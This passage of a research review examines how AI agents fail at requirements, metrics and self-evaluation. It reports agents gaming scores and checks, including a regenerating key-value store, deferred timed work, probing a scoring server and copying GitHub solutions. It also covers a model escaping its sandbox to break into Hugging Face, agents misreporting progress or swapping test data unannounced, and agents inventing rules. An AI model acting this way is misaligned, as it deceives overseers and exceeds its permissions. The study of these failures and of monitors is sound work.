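| S fails to deliver R | Misread requirement (22.2%), unworkable architecture (5.6%) | No good match |
| P fails to satisfy S | Overlooked requirement (27.9%), handling only the simplest case (12.5%), technical difficulty (3.2%), forgetting (1.9%) | Disobeying a task or role specification (13.3%), perhaps acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
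| Verification misses the mistake | Inadequate verification (5.7%) | All three verification types (23.5%) |
| No matching stage | Failure of another feature (21.0%) | Repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, most coordination types |

Some of these placements are debatable. If an agent's own plan counts as its specification, an overlooked requirement is a failure of S, and the share for S in Zeng and colleagues' data doubles from 28% to 56%. The verification row fits poorly because it concerns how failures are detected rather than where they originate. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* records contributing problems separately from primary causes and reports that agents skipped a relevant check or tested a substitute in 198 of the 263 failures (75%).

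The empty cells for R matter most. They are empty because these studies grade agents against the written requirements and so assume that R is correct. Benchmark builders also try to remove bad requirements before testing. Cuadron and Gupta had an AI model write their specifications from the original developers' tests, then had them rewritten until models from three families accepted them. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the screening for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, removed tasks with vague descriptions. The share of failures caused by wrong requirements is therefore close to zero by design. In human defect logs, missing and misunderstood requirements usually made up a tenth to a quarter of the faults.

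Lutz's spacecraft data are a closer match. The main human error behind functional faults there was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and overlooked and misread requirements make up half of the failures Zeng and colleagues reported. But the two sources count different units. One bad design decision can leave a dozen requirements unmet, and a defect log might record it as one fault. Few professional teams would declare a product finished with half its requirements unmet, so human logs probably contain little that resembles the agents' wholesale omissions. The traces are good evidence that agents often fail to carry out the requirements people wrote, but they provide almost no evidence of how often those requirements were wrong.

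### Invented requirements

An agent can also act on a rule that nobody gave it, which Krentsel and colleagues treat as a form of hallucination. The written R stays the same, but the agent behaves as if R contained a requirement that I does not support. For example, an agent building a database might make it delete entries after thirty days without being asked. Unlike reward hacking, this behavior doesn't have to improve any score.

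Agents can also invent facts about the environment, such as a compression function that does not exist. A realistic test would expose that mistake at once, because the call to the function would fail. The thirty-day rule is harder to catch because the program still runs, and a test suite built from R would reveal the rule only if some test kept an entry for more than thirty days.

The two kinds of invention can occur together. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, an agent had to scrap LED boards damaged by condensation. It asserted that water-damaged boards must be stored in a fridge, although these boards were in the warehouse with everything else. Its queries followed logically from that rule. It searched the stock system for a fridge, found no boards there, and assumed that someone had already discarded them.

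*Phantom Guardrails* (2026) tests where such rules come from. An AI model reviewed records of play on a grid and proposed safeguards against failures. In 15 of 60 runs, it proposed a rule against repeating a position or moving to an occupied square. Many board games have rules like that, but this task did not. When the researchers planted a repeated square in the records, the model invented the rule in 13 of 60 runs. When they planted equally noticeable patterns that resemble no familiar rule, such as moves along one diagonal, it invented no rule in any of 180 runs. The model seems to have carried over a rule it knew from similar games. When it had a certified set of rules, the model still remarked on the repetition but described it as poor strategy, not as a violation.

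That experiment shows that agents can invent requirements and suggests a remedy, but it does not show how common this is in ordinary work. Zeng and colleagues' sample cannot show this either, because it contains only listed requirements that an agent failed to meet. An invented requirement would appear there only if it caused the agent to fail a listed one. MAST has no failure type for invented requirements.

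Counting them would also take judgement about intent, because agents have to fill in whatever a specification leaves open. If an agent makes an order form reject negative quantities, most clients would be glad. If it makes the form silently reject orders above a certain size, they might lose business. Both rules are absent from R, and only someone who knows the intent I can say which one is a mistake. An agent could ask, and experiments with clarifying questions test how much that helps.

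## AI agents optimising a metric chosen by people

People can give an agent a metric to improve, such as a program's speed or a prediction's accuracy, instead of a list of requirements. People still choose the metric, and the agent searches for whatever scores best on it. Every metric measures what people want with some error, and that error matters more the harder the agent searches.

### The arithmetic of picking the best score

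Suppose an agent produces a batch of candidate programs and keeps the one that scores highest on a metric. Each candidate has a true value V, which nobody can see, and a score S = V + e, where the error e is independent of V. Let V and e each be normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. S then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best score among 10 candidates averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Since V and e vary equally, on average about 1.1 of the winning score is true value (V) and the other 1.1 is luck (e).

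| Candidates | Winning score | True value of the winner | True value if one candidate in 1,000 has a broken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

In the first three columns, searching more candidates still finds a better one. The winner of 1,000 is worth about twice as much as the winner of 10. But its score also overstates its value by about twice as much, 2.3 rather than 1.1. With a perfect metric, the agent would have found a candidate worth 3.2 among the same 1,000.

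Retesting the winner with a new, independent error would reveal the overstatement, because the new score would on average equal the true value. Averaging several metrics also helps. With four metrics whose errors are independent, the error in the score would have half the standard deviation, and true value would make up 80% of the winning score instead of 50%.

### Large errors, and errors an agent can find

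Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme, but a real metric can be wrong by a very large amount. The last column of the table assumes that one candidate in 1,000 has a fault that adds 100 to its score, whatever its true value. The chance that at least one candidate has the fault is 1% among 10 candidates and 63% among 1,000, and a candidate that has it wins. With 1,000 candidates, the expected true value of the winner drops to 1.0, less than the agent would get by trying only 10. If errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution, the winner of a very large search is worth little more than a candidate picked at random.

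In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to speed up the software that runs a language model. One agent's server reported producing 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second, but according to the logs, the agent had interfered with the measurement. The score is the speed-up, with no upper limit, so no honest entry could match that reading. The entry also passed the benchmark's check that the language model still answers questions accurately, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a minimum of 121.6.

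The arithmetic also assumes that errors fall at random. But an agent that gets feedback can look for errors, and once it finds a rare one, it can use it in every later candidate. Krentsel and colleagues point out that each test failure, benchmark score or profiler report reveals more about what the evaluator E rewards. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that any available action that can raise the score is effectively part of the task.

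Reward hacking doesn't require any intention to deceive. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects, so it empties its dust onto the floor and sweeps it up again. An agent's search for a higher score can also take it far beyond the task. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited a previously unknown flaw in its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's reference solutions.

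*SpecBench* (2026) counts a change as reward hacking if it improves a public metric, which the agent works with, but not a private one. This is practical, but it would also count a candidate that was lucky, because luck does not carry over to a second test either. Somebody has to look at what the program does to tell luck from exploitation.

Reward hacking can become less common as agents improve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote the program that organises its own work, and the researchers selected versions by their grades on a set of tasks. On a separate set of graphics-processor programming tasks, reward hacking fell from 55% of 38 cases in the original version to 39% and then 32% in later ones. The evidence is weak because this is a drop from only 21 cases to 12, and the study does not identify which rewrites caused the drop.

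### The key-value store that stored nothing

The database introduced earlier, which regenerated values instead of storing them, came from a system called Jitskit. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jitskit's agents write a key-value store from scratch for a particular workload. The sixfold jump in throughput came after about 12 rounds without progress, and the program passed every correctness test. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers read requests.

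The program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key. In the team's standard workload of 250 million values of 100 bytes each, this would shrink the stored values from 25 GB to 4 GB, which fits in memory. The program always returned the right bytes, so tests that only compared bytes could not catch it. Liu and colleagues recommend putting hidden randomness into the values and adding tests, such as restarting the store, that it can pass only by keeping its data.

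Another jump in speed came on a recording of real traffic from Meta. The keys in that recording were closely packed whole numbers, and the agent's program used each key directly as a storage position, without the hash function that normally spreads keys across a table. With text keys, two entries could land in the same position and the store would silently return wrong data. But if the real system will only ever have closely packed whole numbers as keys, the design is a legitimate optimisation, and Liu and colleagues say that people should then write this into the workload description. Nobody could tell from the code alone whether the design was a hack, because that depends on whether the assumption about keys belongs in M.

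Jitskit now includes an auditor, an agent that periodically compares the code with the specification and adds tests for any shortcuts it finds. Without an auditor, Claude Code cheated on several of the same specifications. In one case it shortened values to fit a fixed space, and in another it postponed part of the work until after the timer had stopped. With the auditor, Jitskit beat the best existing database on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times. The team had repaired the evaluator after each discovery, so these results should be free of the known shortcuts, but there may be others that both the auditor and the team missed.

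### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes a larger experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The metric was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers.

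Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23 on a task that involved predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Across this task and two others, on maths and coding, they found several shortcuts:

- On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and chose that answer.
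- On coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which AI model had written each program and which models' programs were more often wrong.
- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next round.
- Agents changed one prediction, resubmitted the whole set and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer to that question.

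Keeping the luckiest seed is the selection effect in the table above. The other shortcuts are errors that the agents searched for. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, although they had worked hard to remove exploitable patterns from the data. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified the entries that used hacks.

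The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents had unlimited feedback from the test set. But when the researchers applied the best method to the other tasks, changing only its settings, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. This suggests that much of the improvement was real, at least for the small models in the experiment. A second method scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse.

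The researchers also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the method tested was the agents' most effective, but according to the full study it was another method, which had scored 0.78. The study reports no production test of the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the weak result was partly their own fault, because they tried only one simple way of drawing preferences out of the larger model. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models used to develop them.

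### Ten alignment failures

An August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had better results on further tests. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in small AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

The evaluator was much harder to exploit than the one in April. For each fault, the score was a geometric mean of three to five benchmark results, which falls to zero if even one of them shows no improvement. The agents never saw the test questions. Another AI model read each method's code before it ran. A separate program scored the methods and disqualified any that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

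The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The researchers then ran tests the agents had not optimised for. On a benchmark the agents did not know about, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten faults. In Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with a model, the chosen methods did better for almost every fault and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

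The agents' best methods also outscored the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not refine it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' winning score is the best of about 150 and therefore "biased upwards".

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score; one agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its fault. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the researchers warn that an agent more determined to score well could try harder to avoid detection.

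The two studies used different problems, AI models and evaluators, so nobody can say exactly why the second held up better. Averaging several metrics may have helped, because a shortcut on one benchmark is unlikely to work on all of them. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise.

In a test closer to production use, the follow-up had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. But here the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

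Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. Both teams deliberately chose problems with measurable outcomes, so they have good evidence for this view only where a usable metric exists. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare. Noticing such a failure and deciding that it matters is work on R as much as on E, and somebody has to do it before an agent can optimise anything.

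### Amazon's book clusters

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One part sorts millions of books into a hierarchy of clusters. The metric, weighted coherence, measured how similar the books in a cluster were. It averaged the similarity at three levels of the hierarchy, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%.

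The agent found that it could raise coherence by giving the system more codes for labelling books, which produced smaller clusters of more similar books. At the deeper levels, clusters shrank to single books, making the hierarchy unusable. The team had wanted groups that customers could browse, but the metric measured only similarity.

The team restricted the number of levels and added a measure of cluster usability. It now had three criteria: coherence, genre purity (roughly, whether a cluster keeps to one genre) and median cluster size. In 15 runs, with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict and that more tuning would not have helped. A failed search cannot prove this, but the team stopped tuning because of it, and a person instead designed an extra processing step outside the model. The agent never questioned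 the metric, but the team had given it no way to change the metric.

The paper reports that coherence rose from 0.348 to 0.735, a factor of 2.1. One of the changes behind the first big jump was a larger set of codes, so part of the rise may come from clusters being smaller rather than better.

The other part of the system recommends books. Its metric was how often a customer's next purchase was among six suggestions. Engineers had reached 3.79% by hand. The agents' best model scored 6.90% on its best date but averaged 6.18% over 11 dates. Using the average reduces the gain over the engineers' version from 3.11 percentage points to 2.39, assuming that version would have scored the same on every date. About 23% of the headline gain therefore came from choosing a favourable date. The paper does not test either metric against what customers do, although online trials have begun.

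The engineers' version of this second system left out about 83% of the books because they had no purchase history. While working on something else, the agent noticed this from statistics in its instructions and, without being asked, added a way to place those books using their text. An agent with a fixed metric can therefore still act on an unstated intention, at least when it has the relevant facts.

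### How often the tests that people set are wrong

The most thoroughly audited metrics for AI agents are the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks. In each task, an agent tries to fix a real problem reported in an open-source project, and succeeds if its fix passes the tests from the developers' own fix. These tests can be strict enough to reject correct fixes or lenient enough to accept incomplete ones.

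SWE-bench Verified was supposed to have few such errors. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation" that was not named in the problem description. Because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, 59.4% overstates the rate of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may include more.

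OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of them, or 66%. However, 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests, so the 66% is not the share of tasks that gave wrong grades. If we leave out problems with the grading setup and miscellaneous edits, 212 tasks remain, or 29%, close to OpenAI's estimate. In 141 of these, the tests required something that the instructions never stated.

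Other benchmarks have similar problems. *TestJack* (2026) audits DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks used to train agents, and counts a task as faulty only if its tests reject an actual alternative repair or another concrete demonstration shows the error.

| Benchmark | Source | What the audit counted | Share |
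|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Flawed tasks among 138 that o3 often failed | 59% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Calculated from the same audit | The same flawed tasks, out of all 500 | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | Broken tasks, according to AI agents with a human check | 27% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | Broken tasks, according to software engineers | 34% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Calculated from Dan and colleagues | Faulty instructions or tests, without grading-setup problems | 29% |
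| DeepSWE | *TestJack* | Instructions that leave out a requirement | 26% |
| SWE-Gym | *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | Tests that reject a valid repair | 48% |

These errors matter more as agents improve. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Agents must have caused most of the failures at 23%, but faulty tasks could account for most of those that remained at 80%. On the 642 tasks in the cleaned version, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% and fails four. That score may be slightly too high, because one of the audits looked for faults in tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed. But for every revised instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task from the text alone. One revised task had required the name "Sample", but its original instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". No agent passed it before the correction, and all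 five systems the team checked passed it afterwards.

Lenient tests are harder to notice, because nobody complains when a repair passes. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), another team wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to the 30 leading entries. These tests rejected about 20% of the repairs that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 entries changed rank. Agents can also pass without solving the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, one frontier model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked access to the site, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks.

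A reasonable baseline is that about three in ten tasks in a professionally built coding benchmark have a serious fault. The share of wrong grades may be lower, because a test that would reject some correct repairs may still grade most repairs correctly. Tests written specifically to judge an agent may also have fewer faults. OpenAI points out that developers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the agent never sees. On the other hand, most companies do not have five engineers review each doubtful test, as OpenAI did. Agents that write their own tests should be compared with this record, not with a perfect human evaluator. However, these agents are also grading their own work, while the people who wrote the benchmark tests had no stake in whether a particular agent passed.

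## AI agents choosing their own tests, specifications and success metrics

An agent that chooses its own metric can go wrong without searching for a flaw, which it would have to do to game a metric that people chose. It may pick a measure that looks reasonable, optimise it honestly and report real gains, yet produce something of no use to the people who asked for the work. Its later checks are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because it designs them around the same idea of success.

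Suppose a programmer misreads ten of 100 requirements, and a tester who reads the same document separately also misreads one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the tester will misread only about one of the programmer's ten, and good tests can catch the other nine. If a single agent writes both the code and the tests from one reading with ten mistakes, both will contain all ten, and every test will pass.

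More effort does not correct a wrong target either. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove this for a simple model of evolution. In each generation, the environment rewards action a with probability p and action b otherwise, and a population grows fastest if a fraction p of its members choose a. If a fraction f choose it instead, the expected loss in the logarithm of growth is

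R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Agents in the model generate variants of themselves and keep whichever scores highest on their evaluator. If the evaluator's target is the wrong fraction, q instead of p, the agents converge on q, and generating more variants only speeds this up. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the formula gives a loss of 0.082. The population grows about 8% less per generation than it could, and after ten generations it is typically less than half the size it could have been. The agents' scores on their own evaluator keep improving throughout. Natural selection can eventually correct the error because it acts on real outcomes, but this may be slow.

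The theorem assumes a wrong target and leaves open how often agents would choose one. Experiments give some idea.

### Choosing benchmarks and metrics

Researchers have to decide which data to test a method on and how to score it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make these decisions. Both use language models to carry out machine-learning projects, from planning to a finished paper.

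The team invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in the fourth position. The team made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, disguised them with random five-letter names and asked each system to choose four. The team also listed the best previous score beside each name, which was higher for the easier datasets.

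Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs. In 82% of these it took the first four on the list, although researchers shuffled the order for every run. A random choice of four would match the first four about once in 4,845 attempts. The AI Scientist v2 named datasets in 350 of 1,000 research plans, and 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the previous scores, that share fell to 18%, roughly what an even spread across the five levels would give.

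Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system favoured datasets on which its own method did well. This is only weak reassurance, because they examined these choices before either system had run an experiment, so neither had any results to favour. A preference for easy datasets will also tend to produce high scores, whatever the reason for it.

The team defined two equally valid versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to items with many different shapes, and the other to items with many different colours. The team then mislabelled some test items so that a simple baseline method would score three to five points lower on one version than on the other. A system choosing a metric to make its results look good would report only the higher score.

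Agent Laboratory seemed to follow the order of the instructions instead. When the shape-weighted version came first, Agent Laboratory used only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten where that version was less flattering. When the colour-weighted version came first, it used both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it used only the shape-weighted version, which was more flattering in those runs, but three runs are too few to show a preference.

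The AI Scientist v2 used neither of the requested metrics in 16 of 40 runs. Its substitutes included measures it had devised and training loss, which shows how well a model fits its training data rather than how well it handles new data. Luo and colleagues found these choices unexplained but saw no evidence of deliberate misuse.

Both systems sometimes changed the test data too. In another experiment, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so an honest method could not be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the evaluator E by testing on part of the data or on data it had generated itself, without looking at the answers, and its papers did not always mention this. In a similar case, Agent Laboratory recorded its reason in the log as faster training or prototyping. A shortcut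 taken for convenience, with no attempt to cheat, could therefore inflate a score by 30 points.

The clearest bias was in how the systems chose which experiment to carry forward. The team gave each system's selector five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test results all ranked them in the same order. The team then reversed the order of the test results and left the training and validation results unchanged.

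| Selector's choice, in 200 trials per condition | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, when all results agree | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| The same candidate, after the team reversed the test results | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Candidate with the worst training and validation results, after the reversal | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Test data should be used only for a final check. A system that uses test scores to decide what to report partly selects for luck, as in the earlier calculation about picking the best candidate. The developers share the blame because they gave the system access to the test results.

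These experiments cover two systems, one artificial task and models from 2025. They are good evidence that a system can make consequential choices for no good reason, but they aren't good evidence that current agents still choose the first option on a list.

### Six days on an open research question

A larger trial gave newer agents a real research question and left most of the other choices to them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. In the project, called CRUX, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to graphics processors for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

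One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's "personas" by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, has become materially less accurate on new data. The agents did all the engineering without help, except that the researchers patched one bug in the software that ran them. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The personas paper received an overall mark of 2 out of 6 and the detector paper received 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

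Many of the reviewers' complaints were about the evidence the agents chose. To measure a trait such as cheerfulness, the personas agent counted how many of the model's words came from a list associated with that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, which would naturally contain such words, so the score could rise without any deeper change in persona. The human reviewer called the measure "potentially circular".

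The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, and none worked well. It concluded that no such signal could help and wrote a paper arguing this. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had in effect changed its success criterion from building a detector to showing that nobody could build one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study design may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper.

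The agents' own reviews caught many of these faults. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the paper and a conference review form. One subagent pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not mean others would fail. Another asked how a fixed word list could distinguish verbosity from topic. The subagents never recommended acceptance, but they mostly gave a "weak reject", while the human experts were harsher.

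The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent had discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never looked for another. Both agents gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool, which was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Each agent finished with more than half its model credits unspent.

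These failures do not look like reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Seven of the 12 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected to find selective reporting.

The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. The core team disclosed that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Because both papers were poor, the trial doesn't show whether the reviewing subagents recognise quality or reject everything.

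Most of the problems recurred when GPT-5.6 Sol was given the TabPFN question in OpenAI's own agent software. It did find a dataset with a real shift to test its ideas on, whereas the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Newer models have since replaced both models used in the trial, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with stronger ones.

Two studies from October 2026 help separate choosing a research direction from carrying it out. In *Into the Unknown*, an author of each original paper supplies a direction for follow-up work and the criteria for judging it. *Beyond fabrication* reports that nine agents made 135 submissions across 15 papers, and none passed all three stages of grading. Only 21 passed the first stage, which covers research integrity, such as whether reported numbers match the recorded outputs. The standard is strict because a submission must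 meet every counted criterion at a stage. An agent that met each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. The grader was also an AI model, but the result still suggests that a poor choice of direction is not the only thing holding agents back.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose the research question as well as carrying out the study. Two AI reviewers rated the five resulting papers fairly high for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) but lower for novelty (3.0 and 2.2) and generality (2.6 and 2.0). In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. An agent can thus carry out a study correctly and still learn little because it chose a question whose answer was unlikely to surprise anyone. No human expert graded these papers, so the scores are only a rough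 guide.

### Fifty-four claims of improvement

An agent may also get a clear goal from people but judge its own progress toward it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase signups. Whether simulated users signed up depended on four features: a clear button, page size, the number of steps and text length. The agent had no access to the simulator.

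In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, testing each in three runs of six cycles. Every run started from about 33 signups.

| Evaluator | Share of accepted changes that did not help | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 77 |
| A stronger AI model that read the files and changes | 44% | 87 |
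| The simulator's count of signups | 0%, by design | 113 |

When the simulator's count determined whether a change was accepted, the agent also learned the current count and how much its change had moved it. This extra information seems to have made little difference. In three further runs, the agent learned only whether each change had been accepted, and signups still averaged 110 at the end.

In the main comparison, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes left signups flat or reduced them. In one run that relied on the agent's claims, it removed unnecessary steps, rewrote the page and raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added a testimonial and other standard marketing features, calling each one an improvement, and signups fell to 91. The early changes were so plainly useful that almost any judge would have approved them, but later on, a change that sounded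 good did not necessarily work.

An agent asked to increase signups may say that its change will do so only to state the change's purpose, without having judged whether it will work. The 54 claims are therefore better evidence that such claims make a poor test than that the agent judges poorly. The stronger model is a fairer test of judgement. The published rates imply that four of the nine changes it accepted were harmful and that it rejected three of the eight good changes.

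In a second task, the evaluators could see everything that counted as success. The page had to meet five requirements, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model now accepted no useless changes, whereas half of the changes accepted on the agent's own claim were useless. So the model could judge well when it had a specification to check against. In the signup task, it didn't know which features these users responded to, which are facts about the world W that it could not have learned by reading the files more carefully.

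This was a pilot with one agent model, and the 56% depends on how Park and Choi set up their simulated users. After registering the study, they also changed their definition of false progress to one that makes more sense. The original definition counted a change as false progress only if it had exactly zero effect, which would have excluded every harmful change and given all three evaluators a score of zero.

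Park and Choi built the experiment after seeing something similar in a working web service. An agent there ran for about six weeks and judged its own cycles by whether they produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while measures such as signups, payments and web traffic stayed at zero or flat. The agent noticed the stagnation, but could count that observation as another new analysis. This is a single uncontrolled case, but it shows how a poor criterion can let an agent treat evidence of failure as success.

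### Tests, specifications and rubrics written by AI

Coding agents set their own criteria when they write tests. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, agents did much better on their own tests than on tests adapted from the original packages. This could be because the agents' tests were wrong or too easy.

A test needs an input and an expected result, and AI models seem to have more trouble with the expected result. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests from descriptions of programming problems and then examined the incorrect ones by hand. On six of seven benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected result, and the rest had a bad input.

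A model writing a test can take the expected result from the requirement or from what the code does. Taking it from the code is risky when the code is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests written from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, down from 25%. People often judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much of the changed code they run, and a test that treats a bug as correct behaviour can do well on both measures.

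*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. Five AI models wrote checks for ten real bugs, using a requirement for each, and the checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the existing code. But the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the faulty code with its repair, so it described exactly the behaviour in question, and few agents get such precise instructions. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that agents should write tests from the requirement before they see the code. This would stop them from copying mistakes in the code, but they could still misread the requirement.

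If an agent generates several programs and keeps the one that agrees best with its tests, those tests are weak evidence that the program is ready for release, because they helped select it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) asks when tests written by agents can count as independent evidence for a release decision, and notes that AI evaluators tend to favour their own output.

Suppose an AI model writes a formal specification for a function that should return the largest even number in a list. The model might require only that the result be even and in the list. Every correct program satisfies that specification, but so does a program that returns the smallest even number. The specification is correct but too weak, like the Lean statements that were easier to prove than their authors intended. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites research showing that correctness and strength need to be measured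 separately.

Human review may not fix this. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how reliably developers could tell whether specifications of this kind were correct, and found that they judged poorly and with too much confidence. A match between the AI's version and a human-written reference does not establish that the expected result is right, as *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out.

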